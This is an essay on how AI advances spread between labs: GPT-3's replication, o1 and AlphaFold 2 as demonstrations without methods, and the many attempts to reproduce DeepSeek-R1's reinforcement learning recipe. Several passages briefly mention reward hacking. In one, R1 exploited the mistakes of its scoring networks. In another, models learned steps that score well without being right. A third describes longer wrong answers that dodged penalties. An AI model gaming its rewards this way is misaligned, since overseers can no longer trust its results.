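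OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights or the software that trained it. Other groups gradually developed what was missing through what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, datasets, smaller models and published methods makes it easier to build a large model that nobody has shared.

Much of the software that made OPT possible came through such a chain. Nvidia based its 8-billion-weight model, Megatron, on the design of GPT-2 and released the code in September 2019. In April 2021 Nvidia's researchers and their colleagues explained how to divide a much larger model among thousands of GPUs, and the public Megatron-LM code implemented the method. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all built on the code. Black found the tools frustrating and slow to adapt, but was glad to have them.

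EleutherAI helped the result spread even though it never matched GPT-3. It built the Pile, a large public collection of text, and Zhang and colleagues used part of it to train OPT, leaving out other parts that seemed to make training unstable in a smaller trial model. Meta then released its training code, a logbook of the problems it had run into, and a range of smaller models, and offered the largest model to researchers on request.

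Cottier rated software tools as the most important part of these cascades so far, followed by the details that build up across many papers, with small models and datasets lower. A group can learn exactly how the design works from a small model, but it normally has to train the large one from scratch. No single release looks decisive, which is a problem for anyone trying to slow a model's spread. Nvidia's code alone did not give anyone a copy of GPT-3, and most of the compute cost remained, but the code saved several teams from solving the same engineering problem.

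### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly every interval here is measured from GPT-3, which may have been unusually hard to copy. A reader of the study pointed out that rivals with modest resources soon caught up with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, one of those rivals, used about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-3, on chips that were up to six times more efficient. That fits his view that cost slowed efforts to copy GPT-3, although two cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

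The data are also thin. In the notes to his public database, Cottier warns that it is incomplete and that its sources are not necessarily the most reliable. He got some information from the developers of Gopher, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, but mostly failed to get answers from the teams he studied. He also could not see unpublished models. One reader guessed that Anthropic, whose founders included people who had built GPT-3, had privately matched that model by about mid-2021.

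Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's publications, another group would have needed about six months to produce a model like GPT-3. This is his least certain figure and the one that matters most for secrecy. He first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than people expected. Based on average growth in training compute, a model of that size would have appeared 25 months later. The same trend suggested only two months after allowing for the unusually large models that often appeared, and a researcher's remark suggested about a year. His weighted average was 11 months. He cut it to six, partly because Turc had found GPT-3 impressive engineering but not surprising, and widened the range to between 1 and 18 months because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans.

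The true figure may have been lower, because DeepMind was already building larger language models, and a group that read the scaling laws in January 2020 could have decided to try something similar by the summer. But nobody announced a comparable model until Naver did, a year after GPT-3. A year is more than enough time to build one, so most of the followers probably started only after they had seen OpenAI's result. If six months is about right, keeping the idea secret would have delayed the best-equipped rivals by at most that long. The cost of compute kept most other groups out for far longer, even though the paper was public.

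## A demonstration without a method: OpenAI's o1 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI published GPT-3's method, but a leading lab can also demonstrate a result without revealing the method behind it. OpenAI did this in September 2024 with o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepMind did much the same in late 2020 with AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but published the method the following summer.

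Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier for rivals to justify spending on the problem and to continue after failed attempts. The leader usually also describes the approach in general terms, which narrows what is worth trying. Users can pick up further clues, such as how long the system takes to answer and whether taking longer helps.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too. The name refers to Roger Bannister's 1954 run, the first mile in under four minutes. John Landy beat Bannister's time 46 days later, but he had been running within a few seconds of four minutes since 1952, so it is hard to say how much Bannister's example helped him. It is also hard to say how much the examples of o1 and AlphaFold 2 helped the laboratories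 that followed.

### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's post *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 and consisted mostly of test scores. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems at the first attempt. The o1-preview model, released to the public that day, solved 45%, and the full o1, not yet publicly available, solved 74%.

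OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to make better use of its chain of thought, the text it writes while working toward an answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, one showing that it rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other that it rose with the time the model spent on each question. Both graphs used a logarithmic scale for compute, so a steady rise means that each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of points.

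The first graph was probably the most useful part of the post for rivals. Like GPT-3's smooth improvement with size, it suggested that a bigger budget would keep improving results. The post also listed habits o1 had learned in training, such as noticing its own mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and changing its approach when stuck. OpenAI included o1-preview's chain of thought for several hard problems, which showed imitators what a successful copy's reasoning should look like.

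OpenAI did not say how it rewarded o1, which problems it trained the model on, how large the model was or how much compute it used. It also showed users only a model-written summary of the chain of thought. It gave several reasons, including "competitive advantage" and wanting to be able to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. If OpenAI had shown that reasoning, rivals could have collected it and trained their own models on it.

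Some of what OpenAI did publish may have misled people. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93% by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. For a programming olympiad, a specially trained version of o1 wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit partly with a learned scoring function. This scored nearly 60 points more than submitting at random would have. A reader could reasonably have suspected that search and scoring networks were also key to o1's training.

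### The guesses

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), an academic team trying to build a similar model, listed the main routes researchers were exploring. One was distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The others differed mainly in how they judged the model's work. Suppose a model writes a ten-line solution to a mathematics problem and makes a mistake on line four.

- *Plain reinforcement learning* checks only the final answer. The whole solution earns nothing, and the model gets no hint about where it went wrong. Over a very large number of attempts, habits that tend to produce right answers become stronger.
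- *A process reward model* is a second network that grades each step. It can approve lines one to three and reject line four.
- *Monte Carlo tree search* treats the solution like a board game. The program proposes several versions of line four, uses another network to estimate which are likely to lead to a right answer, and spends more effort on those. DeepMind's AlphaGo had used this kind of search to beat the best human players of Go.

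Without hindsight, plain reinforcement learning looks like the weakest of the three, because it gets the least information from each attempt and tree search already had a famous success. Outsiders also had little to check their guesses against. They were "staring at potentially misleading blog posts", according to *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects.

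### Ten weeks, then four months

DeepSeek (2024) put the first public rival, R1-Lite-Preview, online on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. DeepSeek claimed similar performance to o1-preview on two mathematics tests and let users watch the model's reasoning. It also published a graph in which accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, so it had evidently reproduced one of the two effects OpenAI had shown.

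The new model was narrower than o1-preview. *Reasoning Revealed* reports DeepSeek's figures, in which the model came first on three of six reasoning tests against o1-preview and several older models. A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged it weaker than o1-preview outside mathematics and coding. The poster had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

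Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in late November. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the full R1 and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented Kimi k1.5. The AIME scores below are for a single attempt at each problem and mostly come from the developers.

| Model | Developer | Public from | Time since o1-preview | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | – | 44.6% |
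| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks | 52.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | late November 2024 | 11 weeks | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4 months | 79.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 4 months | 77.5% |

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with a December 2024 version of o1, which scored 79.2% on the 2024 exam, slightly below R1. On the 2025 exam, which R1 could not have seen in training, o1 scored 80% and R1 75%. So just over four months after OpenAI announced o1, R1 had roughly matched it in mathematics. Interconnects described R1 as "in the ballpark" overall, but warned that being sure would take a lot of work. OpenAI already had a stronger model, o3, which was not yet generally available.

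In January, OpenAI was charging $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek was charging $2.19 for R1. Interconnects attributed o1's high price partly to OpenAI having had the only such model on the market.

Compute was less of an obstacle than it had been for GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If these estimates are even roughly right, a follower could reach o1's level with much less compute, and most of the delay came from finding out what worked.

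### Why the simple answer was hard to see

R1 and Kimi k1.5 both relied on plain reinforcement learning, with no tree search and no network grading each step. DeepSeek's list of failed attempts suggests that this approach wasn't obvious beforehand.

Guo and colleagues tried process reward models and ran into three problems. In general reasoning, it is often unclear where one step ends. Grading a step is also difficult, since automatic grades may be unreliable and human graders are too slow for large-scale training. And when a network assigns the rewards, the model being trained learns to write steps that score well without being right. To counter this, the DeepSeek team would have had to keep retraining the grader, and they decided that the benefit didn't justify the extra compute.

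They also tried tree search. A Go player has a limited number of legal moves, but a language model can continue a sentence in vastly more ways, so the team limited how far the search could branch. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on a network to distinguish promising partial solutions from hopeless ones, which they found very difficult to train.

Even plain reinforcement learning failed at first. DeepSeek started with two fairly small models, of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The team saw large gains only after moving to models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights.

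Size can't be the whole explanation, because Zeng and colleagues made the same approach work on a model with 7 billion weights. Using only 8,000 practice problems, they raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. They started with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, specialised in mathematics, and later described the Qwen family as unusual. Perhaps a model must already know enough mathematics to get some answers right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

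Another problem was that developers commonly fine-tuned a model on short worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Zeng, Huang and colleagues reported in a 2025 talk, *SimpleRL*, that the more of this fine-tuning they did on one 24-billion-weight model, the worse it did after reinforcement learning. They suggested this as a possible reason earlier attempts had failed. A careful laboratory could have followed the usual practice, seen little benefit and dropped the idea.

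Knowing about o1 helps a team at exactly this point, because it changes how much a failure should discourage them. If p is the team's initial belief that the approach can work at all, and any one set-up has a 25% chance of succeeding when it can, then after four failures the belief should be:

p × 0.75⁴ / (p × 0.75⁴ + 1 − p)

A team that started at 20% ends up at about 7% and would probably stop. A team that started at 90%, because OpenAI had said that reinforcement learning was behind o1, is still at 74% and has reason to try a fifth set-up with a bigger model. The numbers are invented, but DeepSeek did move on to a bigger model after its small ones failed.

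### AlphaFold 2: close, but no match

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape is slow and expensive, so they want to predict the shape from the order. Every two years a contest called CASP tests prediction programs on proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 by a wide margin at the end of November 2020.

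According to Epoch AI, outsiders then knew that AlphaFold 2 was a single trained system that went from a comparison of related proteins to a three-dimensional shape. They also knew that it used attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, and that the part that built the shape treated a rotated protein as the same protein. They did not know the detailed design, the error measures DeepMind had used in training, or its other training techniques.

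Using this information, a small academic team led from the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI says this took less than seven months. The team's paper appeared in a journal on 15 July 2021, about seven and a half months after the contest and on the same day DeepMind published its own.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. On the CASP14 proteins, its average TM-score, which measures how well a predicted shape fits the real one, was about 80%, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read these figures off a chart, so they are approximate. A perfect score is 100%, so RoseTTAFold's shortfall was about twice AlphaFold 2's. It would clearly fail the 2% tolerance that Cottier used for language models, so it counts as a reimplementation of the general idea rather than a replication.

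Cost does not seem to explain the difference. The team trained RoseTTAFold on 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs for four weeks, which Epoch AI converts to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of its estimate for AlphaFold 2. That figure is consistent with a top speed of about 31 trillion operations per second per chip. At the V100's maximum of 125 trillion, the same calculation gives nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than AlphaFold 2 used. So it is unclear which program took more compute, but 64 chips were within reach of a university.

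DeepMind's paper supplied the missing design and training details. The Washington team had finished without them, so the ten-point gap is a rough measure of how much those details helped, though DeepMind may also have had more engineers and more computing power for experiments.

### Who was already on the way

Both groups of followers built on earlier work. The Washington laboratory had worked on predicting protein structure for more than twenty years and regularly competed at CASP. It had the data, software and biologists it needed, and would surely have kept improving its methods if DeepMind had never entered. In November 2020 it learned that a far better result was possible, and roughly which kind of network had produced it.

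Researchers had also explored the main ideas behind o1 before its release, according to RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, which adds that the method may only have become practical once the underlying language models were good enough. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, introducing its interview with three of o1's developers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. If so, several of them were probably working on it by 2024.

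DeepSeek had a head start, having published GRPO, R1's training method, seven months before o1. Guo and colleagues also describe training a 7-billion-weight model called Qwen2-Math with plain reinforcement learning, which raised its score on the AIME to 22.3%, against 7.9% for the standard version. They write that they experimented on this model "prior to the launch" of o1, so that it could not have learned from other models' reasoning. This could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before September 2024, in which case it had found the essential idea by itself, or only that Alibaba had released Qwen2-Math by then. Either reading fits the wording, and how much OpenAI's announcement contributed depends heavily on which is correct.

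Zeng and colleagues are a clearer case of partial independence. They published their results five days after R1 and said that they had done many of the experiments before seeing it and had arrived at a similar method independently. But they were openly trying to build a model like o1, so their work was not independent of OpenAI.

The same is probably true of R1 and Kimi k1.5. Neither team could have copied the other's paper, since both came out on the same day. Staff may have talked, and DeepSeek may have gained something from OpenAI's outputs, although a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. Still, three teams reached the same simple method within a few months of o1, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement and what was already public were enough for a capable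 group to work out the rest.

### What the silence bought

The four months between o1 and R1 are an upper limit on the time OpenAI gained over DeepSeek by withholding the method. Even if OpenAI had published everything on 12 September, DeepSeek would have needed time to collect problems with checkable answers, write the training software and run it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. If DeepSeek's work had taken that long, OpenAI gained only about six weeks. If it had taken six weeks, OpenAI gained nearly three months.

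It could also have been close to zero, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a large language model that it released only in December 2024, and might not have had a good enough base any sooner. One to three months is a reasonable estimate for the best-prepared followers, but zero is a real possibility.

Release dates may also overstate how long rivals took to understand the method. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic had its own reasoning model working within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although it did not release one until February 2025. If the rumour is true, secrecy delayed Anthropic by two weeks at most. Nobody has confirmed it, and a small working version would not have performed as well as o1.

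For AlphaFold 2 the delay was probably longer, at least for anyone who wanted to match it. The Washington team had not matched it after seven and a half months, when DeepMind published the method. Withholding the method could have delayed a full match by up to that long. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the Washington team had spent those months building its own system and could use DeepMind's details more quickly once they were published.

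All of these estimates start from the day the public saw the result. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and during that period its rivals had neither the method nor proof that it worked. This delay may have protected OpenAI's lead better than withholding the method after the announcement did, but outsiders cannot tell how long it lasted because they don't know when OpenAI first got the method working.

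## A published method without data or code: DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained R1 and released the model's weights for anyone to download. Interconnects noted the next day that the licence also allowed companies to build on the model and train on its answers. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code. Imitators therefore knew much more about R1 than they had about o1, but still had to work out the kind of details that Google had released with the transformer.

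Four days after DeepSeek published its paper, a small group released what it called a reproduction of R1-Zero, the simpler of the paper's two models. The reproduction cost less than $30 to run. More copies followed within days, but most repeated only a small part of what DeepSeek had done.

### Rewarding only the final answer

R1-Zero and R1 both started from V3-Base, a version of DeepSeek's V3 language model trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them to produce each token.

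DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. It gave V3-Base a question and a short instruction to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set labels. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for using the labels properly. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it ran the model's code on prepared test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check the answers.

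According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%.) The answers grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly went back over its own work. In one example it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment" and began again. Many imitators tried to reproduce this behaviour.

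Some of the change may have come from a higher limit on answer length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The word "wait" was rare for most of the training and became common only after about step 8,000.

### GRPO, worked by hand

DeepSeek turned these rewards into changes in the model's weights with GRPO, its 2024 method of comparing several answers to the same question. The comparison gives each answer, with reward r, an advantage, A:

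Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. Leaving out the reward for format, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the first answer and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. So:

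- the correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73
- each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58

Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any wrong step in the correct answer. Over millions of answers, these errors should largely cancel out.

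GRPO keeps the model from changing too abruptly in two ways. The first, called clipping, limits how much the training objective can improve when an answer becomes more or less likely than it was when the model wrote it. With a limit of 0.2, for example, making a good answer more than 20% likelier doesn't improve the objective any further. GRPO also subtracts a small penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

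The usual alternative, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), is an older method that uses a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This network is typically about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is very hard because the model may later correct an earlier mistake.

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is below 2%. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which matters a lot when judging the copies.

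### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers. People rewrote some in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
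2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set.
4. It ran a last round of 1,700 reinforcement learning steps. In the final 400, learned scoring networks also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek kept this part short because the model began to exploit the networks' mistakes.

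R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, less than two points above the 77.9% that the revised paper reports for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's simple recipe therefore accounted for most of the mathematical ability, and a small team could hope to reproduce it without the rest of R1's training.

### What imitators had to fill in

In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the attempts to replicate the model, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe what DeepSeek had left out:

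- the questions it used for reinforcement learning
- the 800,000 examples it used for fine-tuning
- the training settings for both kinds of training
- the software, including the details of the reward system

About a week after R1's release, Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing data and code. Some readers thought the launch post, *Open-R1*, announced a finished copy of R1, but its author explained in a reply under the post that it only introduced the project.

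The table lists the best-known attempts. The dates for DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepScaleR come from other people's descriptions of the work, so each was public by the date shown, possibly weeks earlier. A dash means no figure is available.

| Project | Public by | Starting model | Training data | Hardware or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 24 January 2025 (4 days) | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | number puzzles | under $30 | self-checking appears |
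| SimpleRL | 25 January (5 days) | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 8,000 problems | – | AIME 16.7% → 33.3% |
| Mini-R1 | 30 January (10 days) | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3 billion | 50,000 number puzzles | 4 GPUs for 6 hours | puzzles solved: 25% at step 100, 50% at step 450 |
| DAPO | 30 March (10 weeks) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17,000 problems | – | AIME 50.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | early May (15 weeks) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 129,000 problems | – | AIME 48.1% |
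| DeepScaleR | early May (15 weeks) | a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers | 40,000 problems | – | AIME 28.9% → 43.1% |
| Open-R1, first step | 26 May (18 weeks) | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 350,000 of R1's answers | – | AIME 52.7%, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent |

### Days: showing the effect on a puzzle

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Countdown game, in which a player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 14, 70 and 80 can reach 85 with 80 + 70/14. The game suits a cheap experiment because a program can generate as many puzzles as needed and check any answer instantly. The published script runs on two GPUs.

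*Mini-R1* (Schmid, 2025) turned the same idea into a tutorial. After 50 training steps the model had learned the required format, and after 450 it solved half the puzzles. In some early solutions it tried one combination, saw that it missed the target and tried another, much as R1-Zero had done with its equation. But after about step 200 it mostly stopped reasoning in words and listed combinations until one worked, a method that suits Countdown but would be little help in a mathematics exam. Schmid suggested several possible reasons for the change, including the model's small size and the narrowness of the task.

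The run took 24 GPU-hours. DeepSeek later said that R1-Zero had taken about 101,000 GPU-hours on a similar chip, roughly 4,000 times as many. The tutorial was not meant to match R1-Zero, but it showed that the rewards could change a model's behaviour and gave thousands of people a way to see this for themselves.

Shared software again helped a great deal. Two weeks after R1's release, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* team reported that TRL, the company's widely used training library, now included GRPO. The programmer Will Brown had already used it to slightly improve a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Anyone who could write a function to score answers could now try the method on a model of their choice.

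### Days to weeks: better small models

SimpleRL was a more serious result. Zeng and colleagues raised their model's score on the AIME from five right answers to ten, though a test of 30 questions is weak evidence. Its average over five mathematics tests, which is better evidence, rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Fine-tuning the same model on solutions to the 8,000 practice problems instead lowered the average to 26.5%. The SimpleRL model also beat Alibaba's own finished version, which averaged 43.8% after fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples and a round of reinforcement learning.

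They used PPO instead of GRPO, so the improvement did not depend on DeepSeek's algorithm. A model that could sometimes solve the problems and a reliable way to check its answers seem to have mattered more.

Many of the SimpleRL experiments predate R1, so the five days mostly measure how long Zeng and colleagues took to write up work that had become topical. They don't show that a university group could replicate R1-Zero at small scale in that time. The four months since OpenAI announced o1 are a better upper limit on how long the idea took to reach the group. TinyZero and Mini-R1 are clearer examples of people responding to R1, but both used much easier tasks.

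DeepScaleR shows how releases build on each other. It started with one of the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and used reinforcement learning to raise the model's AIME score from 28.9% to 43.1%. The resulting model can run on an ordinary computer, and its score is close to the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. Training allowed answers of up to 8,000 tokens at first, then 16,000 and finally 24,000, and the score improved each time. But much of the model's ability came from R1, so DeepScaleR provides little evidence of how quickly outsiders could have reached this score with only the R1 paper.

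### Months: matching DeepSeek at the same size

DeepSeek had also tried the R1-Zero method on Qwen2.5-32B, a model that Alibaba had already released. The resulting model scored 47.0% on the AIME and 91.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Outsiders could start from the same weights, so they could fairly compare their own results with these scores.

Several teams matched DeepSeek's result. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun, scored 48.1% and 92.2% using ordinary PPO. ByteDance's DAPO scored 50.0% on the AIME with only 17,000 problems, and was public less than ten weeks after R1. Another project, VAPO, had reached 60.4% by the time of the survey. Outsiders had thus replicated DeepSeek's result at this size in about two months, and companies with plenty of engineers had done much of the work. None of these projects matched the 72.6% that DeepSeek had got by training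 the same Qwen model on R1's answers.

Nobody in the survey had repeated the process on V3-Base, although its weights were public. Cost doesn't explain this very well. In *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gave the following costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
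| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out the training of V3-Base and DeepSeek's earlier experiments, but a group that downloaded V3-Base would not have had to pay for its training. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run was $12 million, about 40 times that total. An outsider would still have needed 512 high-end GPUs at once and software that could run reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek had built a system that kept moving models in and out of the GPUs' memory, but had not released the code.

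Motive probably mattered too, as it had with GPT-3. By the time of the survey, about 100 days after R1, ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 had scored 86.7% on the AIME and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had scored 85.7%, both well above R1's 79.8%. A company that could beat R1's score had little reason to spend months making an exact copy. Both companies used their own base models and data, and Alibaba had released a reasoning model two months before R1, so these models were not replications. Still, DeepSeek's rivals took about three months at most to match it in mathematics.

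### Two weeks in a debugging log

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) project had the paper, a working library and plenty of public interest. Its page set out three steps: train small models on R1's answers, repeat the R1-Zero process, and then repeat the whole sequence that led to R1. The team completed the first on 26 May 2025. A year later, the page listed neither of the others as complete. The team may have moved on, but its notes from the second step show how much the paper left for others to work out.

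*Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (lewtun, 2025) is a public log that a team member kept from 30 March to 11 April. The team wanted to match DeepSeek's result with a 32-billion-weight model, starting with trials on a model with 7 billion weights. On 1 April the team found a serious bug in the program that checked answers. The program could not read some simple correct answers, such as "6", and it gave the model full marks whenever it could not read the reference answer.

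With the checker fixed, the model's answers grew longer partway through training, until some became strings of unrelated words. Replacing the reference copy with the current model every 100 steps helped, as did ignoring answers that exceeded the length limit. The reward for using the right labels also caused trouble. The model never learned the format under a strict rule, and training became unstable under a looser rule with equal weight.

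By 11 April, training was steadier and the rewards were rising, but scores on the AIME and MATH-500 rose and then fell, probably because the practice problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. Removing the easiest problems helped, and so did switching to the problems ByteDance had published with DAPO. After nearly two weeks, a well-equipped team had a promising set-up for a small model, partly because ByteDance had shared its data.

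It was also hard to tell whether a copy had succeeded. When Hugging Face tested a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, the model scored 63.0% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0% for the same weights. That gap exceeds the 2% tolerance Cottier allowed for a copy. With only 30 questions, the score depends a lot on how many times the testers run the exam, and DeepSeek's first paper had not said how many runs it used for each test.

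### How much was already in Qwen

TinyZero, SimpleRL, Mini-R1, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO all started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Of the 15 outside projects in the survey's main comparison, 14 used Qwen or a model derived from it, and the other was by Xiaomi, which trained its own model. If Qwen was unusually well prepared for this kind of training, DeepSeek's method is harder to get working with other models than these results suggest.

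According to lewtun, Qwen2.5-7B often put its final answer in a box, the form that checking programs look for, without being told to. Qwen models also sometimes questioned and corrected their own work before any reinforcement learning. An "aha moment" in a trained Qwen model may therefore be a behavior the model already had, which training made more frequent. The SimpleRL team, which tried other model families in a follow-up called SimpleRL-Zoo, considered Qwen unusual.

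Some of the early improvement came from changes in the format of the answers. Zeng and colleagues' base model tended to mix ordinary language and program code in its answers, and training soon discouraged this. A model can gain many points by giving answers in a form that the checker accepts, even if its mathematics hasn't improved.

Longer answers are also doubtful evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe later work by Liu and others, who found that a common form of GRPO divides each answer's effect by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token, so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. Liu's team removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights then scored 43.3% on the AIME, so the method worked at least as well without the two divisions.

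The objection applies to the original too. In the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek wrote that V3-Base's ordinary training text included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". The model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, so the base model more or less has to get some right already.

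Formatting can't explain all of the improvement, though. On the hardest of five levels in one set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training. Xiaomi's model, which was not derived from Qwen, reached 56.4% on the AIME with 7 billion weights. Reinforcement learning clearly makes models much more reliable at solving problems in a single attempt, but it is much less certain whether it also teaches them to solve problems that the base model would never have solved in many attempts.

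With either answer, the speed of diffusion depended heavily on the base model. The method spread in days because Alibaba had already paid to train suitable models and released their weights. If every imitator had needed to train a base model first, far fewer copies would have appeared in January 2025.

### What DeepSeek disclosed in September

The *Nature* paper and its long supplement gave many details missing from the first version. It listed the reinforcement learning data, which included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. The supplement also broke down the fine-tuning data by subject and length, included several of the prompts DeepSeek had used to create it, and gave the number of runs for each test (64 for the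 AIME).

By then, outsiders had worked out some of the most useful settings for themselves. The λ in the table is a PPO setting that controls how much of the final reward reaches the earlier parts of an answer. At the common value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets about 0.6% of the signal, which is too little to be useful when the answer is thousands of tokens long.

| Setting | What outsiders did | What DeepSeek later disclosed |
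|---|---|---|
| Weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy | Schmid cut it from 0.04 to 0.001 in January | 0.001 |
| Replacing the reference copy | lewtun: every 100 steps, in April | every 400 steps |
| λ in PPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero: 1.0, by early May | 1.0 nearly matched GRPO; 0.95 did much worse |
| Clipping limit for making an answer more likely | DAPO: 0.28, above the usual 0.2, in March | 10 in R1's first round |

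Schmid had begun with the settings from DeepSeek's 2024 paper, and training became unstable after about 150 steps. The lower penalty came from a test by the developers of another open library, OpenRLHF, and turned out to be the value DeepSeek had used. Keeping that setting secret therefore delayed others by ten days at most. Some had gone further than DeepSeek and removed the penalty altogether, with good results. The clipping limit was harder to guess. DeepSeek said that a low limit hurt performance and a high one could make training unstable. Outsiders had raised it, but kept it far below 10.

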